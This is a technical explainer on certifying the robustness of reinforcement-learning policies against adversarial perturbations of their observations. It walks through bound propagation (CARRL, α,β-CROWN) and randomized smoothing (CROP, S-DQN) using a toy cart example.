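# Certified robustness of learned policies in continuous and discrete state and action spaces

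## What a certificate for a learned policy says

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take in which situation. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns an observation into an action. In most current work, the policy is a neural network. Such policies play video games and control robots, but small changes to their input can make them fail. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a standard network on the Atari game Pong. It won by 21 points, the largest possible margin, but lost by 21 when they shifted each pixel of its input by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, choosing the shifts to make it play badly.

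Some researchers responded to attacks with better training, others responded with better attacks, and this exchange could continue indefinitely. A certificate of robustness is a proof that a stated property holds for every perturbation in a stated set, including those no attacker has thought of yet. A policy can perform well under attack even when a method cannot certify it. One of the Pong policies that Zhang and colleagues retrained kept all 21 points under attack, but their proof method could not certify any of its actions. Those two results alone don't show whether the policy was robust and the bounds were too loose to prove it, or whether a stronger attack would have broken it.

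Calling a policy "certified" is nearly useless unless the claim also specifies the property, the set of perturbations, the assumptions about the environment, and the degree of certainty.

### The decision process, and a cart

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of each next state, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An episode lasts $H$ steps (the horizon), and its return is

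$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, give one definition that fits nearly every setting in this field. In it, $S$ and $A$ may each be finite, countable or a region of Euclidean space, and $P$ is always a probability distribution. A deterministic environment is the special case where $P$ puts all its probability on one next state.

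A cart on a straight track makes a convenient example. In the continuous version the track runs from −2 to 2 metres, the state is the position $x_t$, and the action $a_t$ is the distance the motor tries to cover in one step, anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. The cart moves by

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is a push from the wind, possibly zero. In the gridded version the track has nine cells, numbered −4 to 4, and the actions are one cell left, stay, and one cell right. Wind, if there is any, adds an extra cell to the right with probability 0.1. Either cart earns a reward of 1 for each step that leaves it on the track. With 20 steps and no discounting, the best possible return is 20.

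The state is the cart's position. The observation is what the policy receives, such as a position reading, and an adversary may alter it. If the cart is at 1.0 and the reading is −0.2, a policy that steers towards the centre pushes the cart further right, and the cart moves from 1.0, not from −0.2. Zhang and colleagues model this as a state-adversarial decision process, in which the policy acts on a false state $\nu(s)$ while the environment continues from the true state $s$. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) also allows the observation to be a random function of the state before any adversary alters it, which covers noisy sensors and policies that observe only part of the state.

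Pushing the cart and falsifying the reading of its position are different threats, but many papers write "state perturbation" when they mean a change to the observation. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) does so in its title, although the perturbations in its model leave the true state unchanged.

### Four separate questions

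The observations and the actions can each be continuous or discrete, and the environment and the policy can each be random or deterministic. All sixteen combinations can occur, so the term "continuous environment" does not fully specify the setting.

The type of observation determines which perturbations make sense. A position reading can be wrong by any small amount, but with a row of nine on/off floor switches, one per cell, an error must flip at least one switch. The observation can also differ in type from the state, as when a cart with a real-valued position has sensors that report only which cell it is in. Camera pixels usually take 256 brightness levels, but Zhang and colleagues rescale them to lie between 0 and 1 and treat them as real numbers. A proof that covers this continuous set of perturbations also covers the discrete ones, though it may be harder to find than one for the discrete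 set alone.

What "the same decision" means depends on whether the actions are discrete or continuous. If the cart chooses among left, stay and right, one can ask whether a false reading would change its choice. If it sends the motor a number, almost any change in the reading changes that number a little, so it makes more sense to ask how much. Mixed settings are common. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) and *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) both combine real-valued observations with a discrete set of actions.

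A start position and a sequence of actions determine the whole episode only if the environment is deterministic. If there is random wind, for example, they determine only a distribution over episodes, and a bound computed for one episode does not carry over to the next. Even a deterministic simulator usually draws its starting state at random. For this reason, although Zhang and colleagues could certify every action in some Pong episodes, they limit the resulting guarantee on the score to the starting conditions they tested.

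In an ordinary decision process, for every random policy there is a deterministic one at least as good. This is no longer true once an adversary controls the observations. Zhang and colleagues prove it with a toy environment of three states and two actions, where an adversary can make one state look like another. Choosing between the actions by coin flip in every state yields a value of 50 from every starting state. Each of the eight deterministic policies does worse than that from at least one starting state. For example, one gets 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. They also show that no policy, deterministic or random, is best from every starting state.

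Randomized smoothing, a family of proof methods that add random noise to the input, often produces a random policy as well. The certificate then applies to this smoothed policy and does not cover the underlying network if it is deployed without the noise.

### What the adversary may change

The usual set of perturbations for real-valued observations is a ball, consisting of all changes $\delta$ whose size, in some norm, is at most $\varepsilon$. The choice of norm matters. Suppose the cart has three position sensors and the adversary shifts their readings by 0.3, −0.4 and 0.

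- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single shift, 0.4.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, 0.5.
- The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute shifts, 0.7.
- The $\ell_0$ "norm", not strictly a norm, is the number of readings changed, 2.

The last one ignores the size of each change, so it suits switches, words and other inputs where "a small change" has no meaning. Units also matter. In their experiments on simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues apply the budget to normalized readings, so converting a budget of 0.075 to metres or degrees requires knowing the scaling.

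Then there is the matter of time. Wu and colleagues give the adversary a budget $\varepsilon$ at every step, in the $\ell_2$ norm. Kumar and colleagues give it one budget $B$ for the whole episode,

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B,$$

to spend as it likes. Li and colleagues use an episode budget too, for any $\ell_p$ norm with finite $p$. The two kinds of budget convert into each other, but badly. An adversary who spends $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps has used $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ in total, so a certificate for an episode budget $B$ also covers a per-step budget of $B/\sqrt{H}$. In the other direction, a per-step certificate at $\varepsilon$ covers an episode budget of only $\varepsilon$, because the adversary could spend everything on one step. For the cart, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ over 20 steps corresponds to $B \approx 0.45$, and a budget of 0.45 permits a single false reading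 of nearly half a metre. Comparing radii from two papers without this conversion is meaningless.

An adversary may also watch the episode and adapt, for instance by saving the budget until the cart nears an edge. A per-step proof that covers every $\delta$ in the ball holds however the adversary picks $\delta$. Adaptation is harder to handle in a smoothing proof. Kumar and colleagues point out that a later perturbation can depend on the noise drawn at earlier steps, so the altered observations no longer follow the shifted Gaussian distribution that the standard proof for image classifiers requires.

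An adversary could target more than the observations. It could change the policy's actions, and Mu and colleagues certify against a limited number of such changes. It could also change the dynamics, for example through a heavier load or a stronger wind. Zhang and colleagues assign that case to the older theory of robust decision processes, in which the policy sees the true state and an opponent picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set. The sensor itself may also differ from its specification. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations (2026)* treats this case for POMDPs, which are decision processes with a partly hidden state. It reverses the usual problem by fixing the tolerable loss of value and finding the largest deviation of the sensor model that stays within it. Finally, the adversary may corrupt the training data before deployment. Liu, Cullen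 and colleagues (2025) certify against this threat in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. This attack changes the policy itself, and the budget is the number of altered records.

### Five claims

With the policy and the perturbation set fixed, one can try to prove several different things.

The narrowest is action stability. For an observation $o$ and every $\delta$ in the set, $\pi(o+\delta) = \pi(o)$. Wu and colleagues define their per-state certificate this way and look for the largest $\varepsilon$ at which it holds; any $\varepsilon$ for which they have a proof is a certified radius. (How to compute one is the business of the next section.) With a continuous action this is hopeless for any policy that reacts to its input, and Zhang and colleagues replace it with a bound on the change,

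$$\max_{\delta} \|\pi(o+\delta) - \pi(o)\| \le U.$$

For the cart, $U = 0.15$ would mean that no permitted false reading alters the motor command by more than 15 centimetres.

Neither claim mentions reward. A third one does: a number $\underline{J}$ such that the return of an episode from a given start never falls below it, whatever the adversary does. This needs an environment without chance, or else a proof that covers every possible gust. Where there is chance, the usual claim is about the expected return, the average over everything random. Averages hide bad tails, so there are variants. Wu and colleagues also bound a percentile of the return, such as the median. Li and colleagues bound

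$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right], \qquad \beta < 0,$$

which penalizes spread. A cart that always earns 10 and one that earns 0 or 20 on a coin flip have the same expected return. At $\beta = -0.1$ the first still scores 10 and the second about 5.7.

The last claim bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state, such as running off the track, and does not involve rewards. A related claim concerns the reach-avoid probability, the chance of reaching a goal without entering the unsafe region on the way. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems (2026)* bounds this probability from below for discrete-time systems with continuous state spaces, and *Training with Hard Constraints (2026)* does so in continuous time. The proofs typically use a supermartingale certificate, a function of the state whose expected value does not rise from step to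 step. If such a function is never negative, starts at 1 or less, and is at least 100 everywhere off the track, the cart leaves the track with probability at most 1/100. Some claims of this kind have no time horizon. For example, Abate and colleagues study properties of infinite runs, such as the cart returning to the centre infinitely often with probability one.

| Claim | Observation | Action | Environment | Policy |
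|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged action | Either | Discrete | Plays no part | Deterministic; for a random policy, an unchanged distribution or most likely action |
| Bounded change of action | Either | Continuous, or discrete with a distance between actions | Plays no part | Deterministic; for a random policy, a bounded change of distribution |
| Lower bound on the return of one trajectory | Either | Either; discrete if the proof lists alternatives | Deterministic, with a fixed start | Deterministic |
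| Lower bound on the expected return | Either | Either | Either | Either |
| Bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state | Either | Either | Stochastic; otherwise the answer is yes or no, unless the policy or start is random | Either |

Proving one of the first two claims sometimes establishes one of the others. In a deterministic environment, if every action along an episode is stable, the adversary cannot change the return. But this argument fails if even one step lacks a certificate, as Kumar and colleagues stress, because every alternative action at that step must then be followed. Zhang and colleagues note that with $n$ uncertified steps and $m$ possible actions at each, the number of episodes to simulate is exponential, namely $m^n$ (their appendix misprints this as $n^m$). For the gridded cart, with three actions at each step, ten uncertified steps give 59,049 episodes and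 twenty give about 3.5 billion.

There is also a general theorem that turns a change of policy into a loss of return. Zhang and colleagues show that for any start, the loss is at most

$$\alpha \cdot \max_{s}\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|.$$

Here $B(s)$ is the set of false states the adversary may show in place of $s$, and $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical action distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They use the theorem to justify a training penalty, and it works well for that purpose, but it is very weak as a certificate. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is 19,802 while the return cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the distance stays below roughly 0.005 in every state. For a deterministic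 choice among discrete actions, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound is vacuous if the adversary can change the action in even one state.

### Sound and statistical certificates

Some proofs are certain if their assumptions hold. A typical example uses bound propagation, which passes intervals or linear bounds through a network layer by layer to enclose every output it can produce for a set of inputs. The policy is safe on the whole set if the enclosure contains no forbidden outputs, and it fails on the whole set if the enclosure contains only forbidden outputs. If the enclosure contains both kinds, the test is inconclusive, and the usual remedy is to split the inputs into smaller sets and try again. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives only the condition for failure as its formal test, which could mislead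 a reader who wants to establish safety.

A sound method never certifies a false claim. A complete one also certifies every true claim, but deciding such properties exactly is NP-hard, even for a single decision of a simple network. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes falsification as the search for an input that violates the specification. Finding such an input disproves the claim, but a failed search does not prove it.

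Statistical certificates rest on samples, so they involve two different probabilities. Suppose the windy cart runs 1,000 times without an adversary and never leaves the track. One may then state, with 95% confidence, that it leaves the track in fewer than 0.3% of episodes. The 0.3% is a bound on how often the wind drives the cart off the track, while the 95% accounts for the luck of the sample, since one such study in twenty could produce a false bound. The result does not yet cover false readings, because no number of random runs can establish what happens in the worst case. Smoothing methods add a theorem that extends what was measured under random noise to every perturbation within the budget. The training procedure of Liu and colleagues is also random, and they treat that randomness separately from the randomness of the environment.

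A certificate's label can be misleading. Wu and colleagues offer an "absolute" lower bound on the return in deterministic environments, and Li and colleagues describe it as deterministic. The search behind that bound is exhaustive, but it relies on radii that Wu and colleagues estimate from sampled noise at a chosen confidence level, so in practice the certificate is statistical.

Confidence also falls over an episode. If each of 20 decisions has its own certificate at 95% confidence, the safe general rule is to add the error probabilities. They sum to 100%, which leaves no guarantee that all 20 certificates hold. Under this rule, 95% confidence for the whole episode requires 99.75% at each step.

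### One step and many steps

Marzari and colleagues divide the field by time. Step-wise verification takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and asks whether any of those inputs leads to a forbidden output. Their example is a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, which must not choose "forward" for any reading within the sensor noise. The environment does not appear in the problem at all, so general-purpose tools for neural networks apply directly. Multi-step verification takes the policy and the environment together and asks whether any episode from a set of starts $X_0$ can enter an unsafe state:

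$$\forall s_0 \in X_0,\ \forall t \ge 0:\quad s_t \notin S_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

A requirement can specify more than which states to avoid. Manganaris and colleagues treat a behaviour as a whole sequence of states and specify which sequences are acceptable using temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". Most available methods, however, analyse one step at a time. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmark for methods that analyse several steps, and only three of the methods they tabulate do so.

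A policy can be stable at every step and still fail. One that always outputs "right" is stable under every perturbation, and it drives the cart off the track. Small permitted changes can also add up. Take two policies for the continuous cart, with no actual wind. One reads the position as $o$, with an error of at most 0.3, and commands $a = -0.5\,o$. The other reads a wind gauge $u$, with an error of at most 0.15, and commands $a = -u$ to cancel the wind. Both have the same step-wise certificate, which guarantees that no false reading changes the command by more than 0.15. Under the first policy the position obeys $|x_{t+1}| \le 0.5\,|x_t| + 0.15$, so a cart that starts at the centre stays within 0.3 metres of it. Under the second, an adversary who reports the same false wind at every step moves the cart 0.15 metres each time, and at step 14 it is off the track. Whether errors fade or accumulate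 depends on the feedback loop between policy and environment, which the step-wise problem leaves out.

Randomness also limits a certificate that covers only the actions at states visited in a test run. A gust can push the cart to a state that run never reached, where the policy's actions are not certified.

Step-wise stability is also more than safety requires. Kumar and colleagues observe that in Pong the paddle's action hardly matters while the ball is far away. Suppose the gridded cart starts in cell 0, without wind, with a policy that moves one cell towards the centre and stays if it is already there. An adversary can shift the reported cell by one at every step. In cell 0 a false report can send the cart left or right, and in cells 1 and −1 it can make the cart stay when it should have moved, so the action is unstable in all three cells. Yet from cell 1 the cart can only stay or go back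 to 0, and likewise from −1, so it never leaves those three cells and its return is 20 out of 20. A step-wise check would certify none of its decisions, but checking all nine cells with three possible reports each, 27 cases in total, proves the cart safe for an episode of any length.

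## Certifying a choice among discrete actions

Deep Q-learning is the usual way to train a policy with real-valued observations and a short list of actions. It trains a neural network, the Q-network, to give each action $a$ a score $Q(o,a)$, an estimate of the return that will follow if the policy takes that action at observation $o$. The policy takes the action with the highest score, $a^*$. That choice is stable if $a^*$ keeps its lead over every other action throughout the perturbation set:

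$$\min_{\delta}\ \min_{a \neq a^*}\ \big[\,Q(o+\delta, a^*) - Q(o+\delta, a)\,\big] > 0.$$

An image classifier also picks the highest of several numbers, and both of the main proof methods come from work on classifiers. But a policy's inputs have no correct labels, so its certificate shows only that the adversary cannot change the decision. For a classifier, a certificate can also establish that no perturbation causes an error, because each test image has a correct label.

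Checking every $\delta$ in a continuous set is impossible, so a proof replaces the minimum with a lower bound that is easier to compute. CARRL obtains this bound by bound propagation and CROP by randomized smoothing. Li and colleagues cover both in their 2026 review of certification methods.

### Bounding the margin

The simplest proof bounds each score separately. If the lowest score $a^*$ can get exceeds the highest score any other action can get, the choice is stable. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) describes a training method that widens the gap between those two bounds. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) uses plain intervals to bound each action's score in a Q-network for radio systems under jamming.

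Bounding each score separately ignores how the scores vary together. For example, if two scores are $o+1$ and $o$, with $o$ anywhere from 0 to 2, the first is always higher by 1, but their ranges, 1 to 3 and 0 to 2, overlap, so the test fails. Bounding the difference between the scores avoids this, and only requires subtracting one row of the network's last weight matrix from another. Either test covers only one budget $\varepsilon$, so finding a certified radius means repeating it with larger and smaller budgets.

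### CARRL, step by step

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced CARRL, and *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) extended it. A warning that a decision is unstable is of little use to a robot, which has to act anyway, so CARRL selects the action with the best guaranteed score.

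Suppose the cart has a reason to linger near the right-hand edge of its track, such as a loading bay, and the choice has come down to staying or moving left. The Q-network has one hidden unit, a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

$$Q(o,\text{stay}) = 10 - 20\,\text{ReLU}(o-1.5), \qquad Q(o,\text{left}) = 9.$$

The sensor reads 1.4, and staying scores 10 at that position. The reading may be wrong by up to 0.3, so the cart could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.7.

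1. Turn the reading into an interval for each input. The tolerances can differ, which matters for a robot whose inputs mix metres, angles and speeds.
2. Pass the intervals through the weights to find the range $[l, u]$ of each hidden unit's input $z$. Here $z = o - 1.5$ runs from −0.4 to 0.2.
3. Sort the units. If $l$ and $u$ are both positive, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged; if both are negative, it outputs 0. If the range straddles zero, the unit is undecided, and two parallel lines enclose it: $\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \le \text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$. In the example the slope is 1/3.
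4. Work back from each score to the observation, replacing every undecided unit with one of its lines: the lower line if the unit pushes the score up, the upper line if it pushes the score down. This gives a linear function $A_a \cdot s + \Gamma_a$ of the true position $s$ that never exceeds the real score. For staying, it is $10 - \frac{20}{3}(s-1.1)$.
5. Find the lowest value of that function over the perturbation set, which has a closed form: $Q_l(o,a) = A_a \cdot o + \Gamma_a - \|\varepsilon \odot A_a\|_q$. Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $1/p + 1/q = 1$ for an $\ell_p$ budget, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget uses the $\ell_1$ norm. Staying gets $8 - 2 = 6$. Moving left gets 9.
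6. Take the action with the highest $Q_l$. The ordinary policy would stay, but CARRL moves left.

With an upper bound $Q_u$ computed in the same way, Everett and colleagues prove a limit on how much CARRL's action can fall short of the best action for the true state $s$:

$$0 \;\le\; \max_a Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_{\text{CARRL}}) \;\le\; \max_a Q_u(o,a) - Q_l(o,a_{\text{CARRL}}).$$

CARRL does not guarantee action stability. If the cart is really at 1.3, the adversary can report anything from 1.0 to 1.6. CARRL stays for readings below 1.25 and moves left for readings above it, so the adversary can choose the action. The adversary gains little, because the two actions' scores at 1.3 differ by only 1. Beyond 1.55, where staying really is worse, every permitted reading is above 1.25, so CARRL always moves left.

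The guarantee applies to the network's scores, and Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the true optimal values. If the network scores staying near the edge too highly, the bound on its scores is still correct but may be wrong about how the cart will perform.

Gaussian sensor noise has no maximum error, so they also suggest assuming an error of up to two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of cases. That figure applies to one reading. As with any per-step confidence, the probability that the assumption holds for every reading falls over an episode.

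### What CARRL achieved

Everett and colleagues tested CARRL in a simulation of a vehicle that moves at 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 changes of heading while another agent crosses its path. The vehicle received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.25 for a collision. The adversary could alter only the other agent's reported position. The Q-network had two layers of 64 units. Attacks sharply increased collisions under the ordinary policy, and raising the error that CARRL assumes reduced them. The return also rose until the assumed error reached about 0.1, but it dropped significantly beyond about 0.2. At 2.0 the vehicle moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues attribute part of this to very cautious moves, which took the vehicle into positions unlike those in training, where the Q-network's scores are unreliable.

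The second test was cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole for up to 200 steps. The ordinary policy's return fell from 200 to 105 when the attack could shift each of the four readings by 0.075. Under the same attack, CARRL with an assumed error of 0.1 had a return of 200.

These returns come from one gradient-based attack and are not certified. CARRL proves only the bound on each decision.

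The bounds were quick to compute, raising the time per decision on a desktop processor from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds in cart-pole and from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds in collision avoidance. Everett and colleagues also tried a tighter but much slower method that solves a linear program for each bound. For assumed errors below 0.1, the two methods chose the same action more than 99% of the time. The quick bounds are looser for larger errors. In one case, the lowest score found by sampling for an action was 0.3, while the guaranteed score was 0.16.

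### What newer verifiers add

Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so step 3 could use a different lower line. In the loading-bay example, CARRL uses a slope of 1/3, and its line falls below zero, although a ReLU never does. This raises the upper bound on the score for staying to 12.67 and the guaranteed limit on CARRL's loss to 3.67. With a slope of 0, the bound is 10 and the limit is 1, which are the true values.

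The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes such slopes by gradient ascent (the "α" part). If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem, for example by treating an undecided unit as two cases, one with a positive input and one with a negative input, so that the ReLU is exactly linear in each. The "β" part includes each case's condition in the bound propagation, and cutting planes add further inequalities that tighten the result. For small networks, the tool can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which uses a yes/no variable for each undecided unit. α,β-CROWN took first place among 13 tools in the 2026 competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

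Enough splitting makes the answer exact, but $k$ undecided units can produce $2^k$ cases. In practice the tool runs until it finds a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports results for α,β-CROWN on image networks far larger than CARRL's. The tool settled every question about VGG16 (a classifier with more than 100 million weights), 84.7% of the questions about an object detector, and 62.5% of those about vision transformers.

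A stability question fits the competition's format directly. The tool looks for an observation in the set at which some other action scores at least as high as $a^*$, and the choice is stable if none exists. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the network runs in finite precision. This leaves a small gap in soundness, since verdicts very close to a tie can depend on rounding.

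Training can matter as much as the verifier. Zhang and colleagues retrained Q-networks for four Atari games with the penalty

$$\sum_{s} \max\Big\{ \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*} \big[Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*)\big],\ -c \Big\},$$

which discourages any margin smaller than a constant $c$. When they estimated the inner maximum by attacking the network, the result was the uncertifiable Pong policy mentioned earlier, and they could not certify any actions in the other three games either. When they used bound propagation instead, they certified 100% of actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner, for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255. Bound propagation cost something in Freeway, where the return without attacks fell from 34 to 30. In RoadRunner the policy scored about as well under attack as without it, although more than half of its decisions had no certificate.

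Papers on robust training often report only returns under attack. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), for example, trains Atari policies with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and attacks them with budgets of up to 5/255.

### Comparing two noise centres

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and replaces its score at $o$ with the average score over many noisy copies $o + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate. An adversary who shifts the observation by $\delta$ only moves the centre of the noise. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the distributions of noisy copies before and after the shift largely overlap, so the average cannot change much, however erratic the network is.

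Let $f$ be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let $p$ be its average when the noise is centred at $o$. We want to know how low its average could be when the noise is centred at $o+\delta$.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, gives the answer. Among all functions with average $p$ at the first centre, the one with the lowest average at the second equals 1 at the points that are most typical of the first centre relative to the second, and 0 elsewhere. (If a function deviates from this, moving some of its weight to points where the second density is relatively lower keeps $p$ the same and reduces the other average.) At a point $x$, the second density divided by the first is

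$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(x-o)\cdot\delta}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This depends only on how far $x$ lies from $o$ in the direction of $\delta$, so the worst function is 1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ and 0 on the other.

That leaves a problem in one dimension. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the average at $o$ to be $p$, the boundary must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $o$ along $\delta$. Measured from $o+\delta$, the boundary lies at $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2$, so the average there is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The same argument in reverse gives the highest possible average. Writing $g$ for the smoothed version of $f$,

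$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(g(o)) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) \;\le\; g(o+\delta) \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(g(o)) + \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, nor does anything about the network.

### CROP's radius for one decision

Wu and colleagues apply this comparison to each action's score. Their smoothed policy averages $Q(o+\Delta, a)$ over the noise and takes the action with the highest average. Scores are not naturally between 0 and 1, so suppose they all lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, and rescale them by subtracting $V_{\min}$ and dividing by $V_{\max}-V_{\min}$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the two highest smoothed scores after rescaling. The smoothed policy's action then stays the same for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

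$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right).$$

The proof follows from the inequality above. A perturbation of size $\|\delta\|_2$ can lower the best action's score no further than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$ and raise the runner-up's no higher than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q_2) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. These two bounds are equal when $\|\delta\|_2 = r$. Every other action starts with a lower score than the runner-up, so it needs a larger perturbation to match the best action.

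With $\sigma = 0.1$, $q_1 = 0.8$ and $q_2 = 0.6$, the values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 0.842 and 0.253, and the radius is $0.05 \times 0.588 \approx 0.029$. At that distance, both scores equal 0.708 in the worst case. Wu and colleagues also prove a simpler bound on how steeply a smoothed score can change, which here would certify a radius of only about 0.013.

A larger $\sigma$ scales up the radius, but it also narrows the gap between the scores $q_1$ and $q_2$. The best noise level therefore depends on the game and the network.

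### The range and the samples

Unlike a classifier's probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1, a Q-network's scores have no built-in limits, so the radius depends on the range we assume for them. Suppose we double the width of that range in the example but leave $V_{\min}$, the network, the noise and the scores unchanged. The policy is the same, but the rescaled scores become 0.4 and 0.3, and the radius falls from 0.029 to about 0.014.

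CROP's algorithm for single decisions, LoAct, estimates the range by running the policy and recording the scores it encounters. Other observations could produce scores outside that range, which would break the theorem's assumption, so LoAct clips every score to the range before averaging. The certificate therefore remains valid even if the estimate is bad, but it can be useless. If the range is too wide, the rescaled scores bunch together, and if it is too narrow, clipping can reduce the best two actions to the same score. Because the certificate covers the policy with clipping, the deployed policy should also clip its scores.

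The exact average over the noise is also out of reach, so LoAct draws $m$ noisy copies and averages their scores. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded random values can stray from its expectation, supplies the margin of error

$$\Delta_m = (V_{\max}-V_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m}}.$$

The true average is more than $\Delta_m$ below the sampled average with probability at most $\alpha$, and more than $\Delta_m$ above it with probability at most $\alpha$. LoAct subtracts $\Delta_m$ from the best action's score and adds it to the runner-up's. If the best action still leads, LoAct puts the adjusted scores into the formula for $r$; otherwise it reports no certificate. Wu and colleagues use $m = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, for which $\Delta_m$ is 1.2% of the range. In the example, this adjustment reduces the radius from 0.029 to 0.026. With 100 samples,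 $\Delta_m$ would be 12% of the range, enough to eliminate the lead of 0.2.

The confidence in the radius is lower than $1-\alpha$. The proof requires a lower bound for the best action and an upper bound for each of the others, since any of them might be the true runner-up. With three actions, each of the three bounds has a 5% chance of error, so the guaranteed confidence is only 85%, and lower still because the same samples are also used to select the best action. Dividing $\alpha$ by three corrects for the three bounds and widens the margin of error only from 1.2% to 1.4%.

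The theorem describes the exact average, but the deployed policy estimates that average from fresh noise samples at each step. A perturbation close to the certified radius may leave the best two actions nearly tied, and then 10,000 samples cannot reliably tell them apart. Smoothed classifiers can abstain in such cases, but LoAct takes the action with the highest sampled average even when it cannot certify that action.

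### Averages and votes

Wu and colleagues tested LoAct on Atari games, using networks trained with several methods. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the networks of Zhang and colleagues tolerated noise with $\sigma = 4$ and reached radii above 2, on pixels scaled between 0 and 1. Networks with standard training had small radii at every noise level. The networks tolerated far less noise in Pong, where $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all methods. Radii in Pong rose and fell periodically during play. Wu and colleagues say the policy is confident, for example, when the ball is flying towards the paddle.

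In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) found that earlier smoothed policies earned much lower returns than the original networks even without an attack, because the networks had never learned to handle the noise. They also objected to the estimated range. Their method, S-DQN, trains a denoising network to clean up the input first and replaces average scores with votes. Each noisy copy counts as one vote for its highest-scoring action, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two largest vote shares. Vote shares always lie between 0 and 1, so no range has to be estimated.

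The loading-bay cart shows how much this can matter. With a reading of 1.4 and $\sigma = 0.1$, staying gets 93.3% of the votes, and the certified radius is 0.15, exactly the distance to 1.55, where the original network switches actions. Averaging with a range of 0 to 10 gives scores of 0.983 and 0.9 and a certified radius of 0.042, although the averaged policy actually tolerates a shift of about 0.119.

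Voting does not account for how bad the losing cases are. At a reading of 1.53, staying gets 58% of the votes across the noisy copies, but its average score is 8.87, against 9 for moving left. Voting therefore keeps the cart near the edge, although averaging the scores would move it away.

Sun and colleagues also showed that testing with standard attacks overstates how robust smoothed policies are. They designed an attack that adds the smoothing noise while it searches for a perturbation. In Freeway, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, S-DQN scored 34.0 without an attack, 32.0 under a standard attack and 6.6 under the new one. In RoadRunner, the corresponding scores were 47,480, 17,740 and 0.

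### Choosing between the methods

| | CARRL | α,β-CROWN | CROP's LoAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations | Any $\ell_p$ norm, with a tolerance for each input | Mostly boxes ($\ell_\infty$) in the competition | $\ell_2$ |
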